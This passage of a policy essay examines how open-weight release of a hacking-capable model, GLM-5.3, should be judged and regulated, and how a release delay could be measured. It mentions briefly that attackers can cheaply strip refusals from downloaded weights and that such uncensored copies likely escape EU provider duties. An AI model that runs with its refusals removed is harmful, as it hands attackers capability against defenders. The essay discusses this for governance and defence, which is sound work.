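This evidence puts GLM-5.3 in the yellow zone on August 28. Z.ai should have offered it only through a hosted service and to vetted partners until testers had shown that a copy with its refusals removed added little to what attackers already had. Some of the evidence appeared only after the release, but Z.ai already had its own exploit scores, and it was already known that attackers can remove refusals. Whether the model belonged in the red zone depends on the limits that a separate framework sets for hacking.

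There is a reasonable case that the model was in the green zone. Attackers were breaking into companies with weaker models, defenders needed a strong model they could run themselves, and no obvious disaster followed the release. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good staged access but don't say which zone the model was in. Three of the framework's eight contributors are from Z.ai, so an outside team should make the same assessment.

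### What the law requires

No law discussed here bans open weights outright, and the EU AI Act relaxes some rules for them. Under Article 53, developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to give certain technical documents to regulators or to those who build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. GLM-5.3 may not qualify for the exemption because its licence sets different terms for very large companies.

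The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Developers of such models, open or closed, have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

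California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish information about how they manage risk. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no general exception for open weights. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties would give the public more information about a release but wouldn't by themselves stop it.

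The computing thresholds could miss GLM-5.3. A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. It would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's computation threshold and about 417 trillion to reach California's. Large models usually train on tens of trillions, so GLM-5.3 is probably far below California's threshold and could be on either side of the EU's. Its extra training in hacking adds to the total, but Z.ai hasn't said how much. A rule based on tested ability would deal with this model better than one based on computation.

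Altered copies are even harder to regulate. Tse and colleagues explain that under EU rules, someone who changes a model significantly can become its legal provider. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the change used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that, so most people who publish uncensored copies probably wouldn't become providers, and neither would the travel agency if it trained a model on its old emails.

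China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* notes that they focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. TC260, a national standards committee, updated its AI safety framework in September 2026. The framework recommends that open-source developers and communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, though criminals can ignore those prohibitions.

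In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable US federal rules specifically for open weights. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering some. The order against Anthropic in June shows how quickly the government can stop a closed service. A similar order about GLM-5.3 could have stopped American companies from hosting it but couldn't have deleted copies in other countries.

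The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers who make their models available in the EU, and the Commission can order them to withdraw a model from that market. These rules are hard to enforce against a company with no business in Europe. Regulators can more easily reach the sites that host the weights. Removing a model from those sites would slow its spread, but people who already had it could upload it somewhere else.

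### When one country acts alone

Critics of release limits usually object that they only shift publication elsewhere. If the US had banned American companies from publishing strong hacking models in August, attackers would still have downloaded GLM-5.3 from China. American developers would have lost customers, and defenders might have become more dependent on foreign models. That month, Axios noted that Chinese developers were pressing ahead as some American ones slowed down.

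That is a strong objection to an American ban, because the best open models are Chinese. It is weaker against a rule that reaches the leading developer. The time such a rule gains is

time gained = the shorter of the required delay and the wait for a comparable open model

If Z.ai had waited 90 days and, after 30 days, Moonshot had published a model that was equally good at hacking, defenders would have gained 30 days. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking in Epoch AI's October ranking, so a longer delay in China would probably have given defenders at least an extra month.

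Defenders don't need every country to agree at first, because only a few companies can train models at this level. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments on tests and minimum release delays would cover most of those companies. Z.ai's voluntary delay and its work with Concordia suggest that some Chinese developers might accept such an agreement. But a company that waits loses customers to faster competitors, so voluntary delays may become shorter as competition increases.

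### Evidence that a release rule works

Before each release, testers could choose several hundred serious flaws that a restricted model had found and record how many affected computers had the fixes on the day comparable open weights came out. Counting published patches isn't enough, since users may not have installed them. The testers would also need to do this for similar flaws found without the restricted model. If 80% of affected computers had the fixes for the first group and 75% had them for the second, early access to the restricted model would have achieved little.

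The rule's tests should also predict what attackers could later make a model do. An independent team could record its estimate before release, then attack the public weights again six months later with newer methods. If the team could then make the model do far more than it had estimated, the next threshold would need a wider safety margin.

Investigators could measure how delays affect crime by comparing exploited flaws before and after several releases, some delayed and some not. They would have to account for each model's capability, because developers are more likely to delay dangerous models. They should also record which releases the rule postponed, how soon another developer published something comparable, and how often defenders lacked a model they needed. If comparable weights usually appeared within a week, the rule would burden defenders and developers for almost no extra time.
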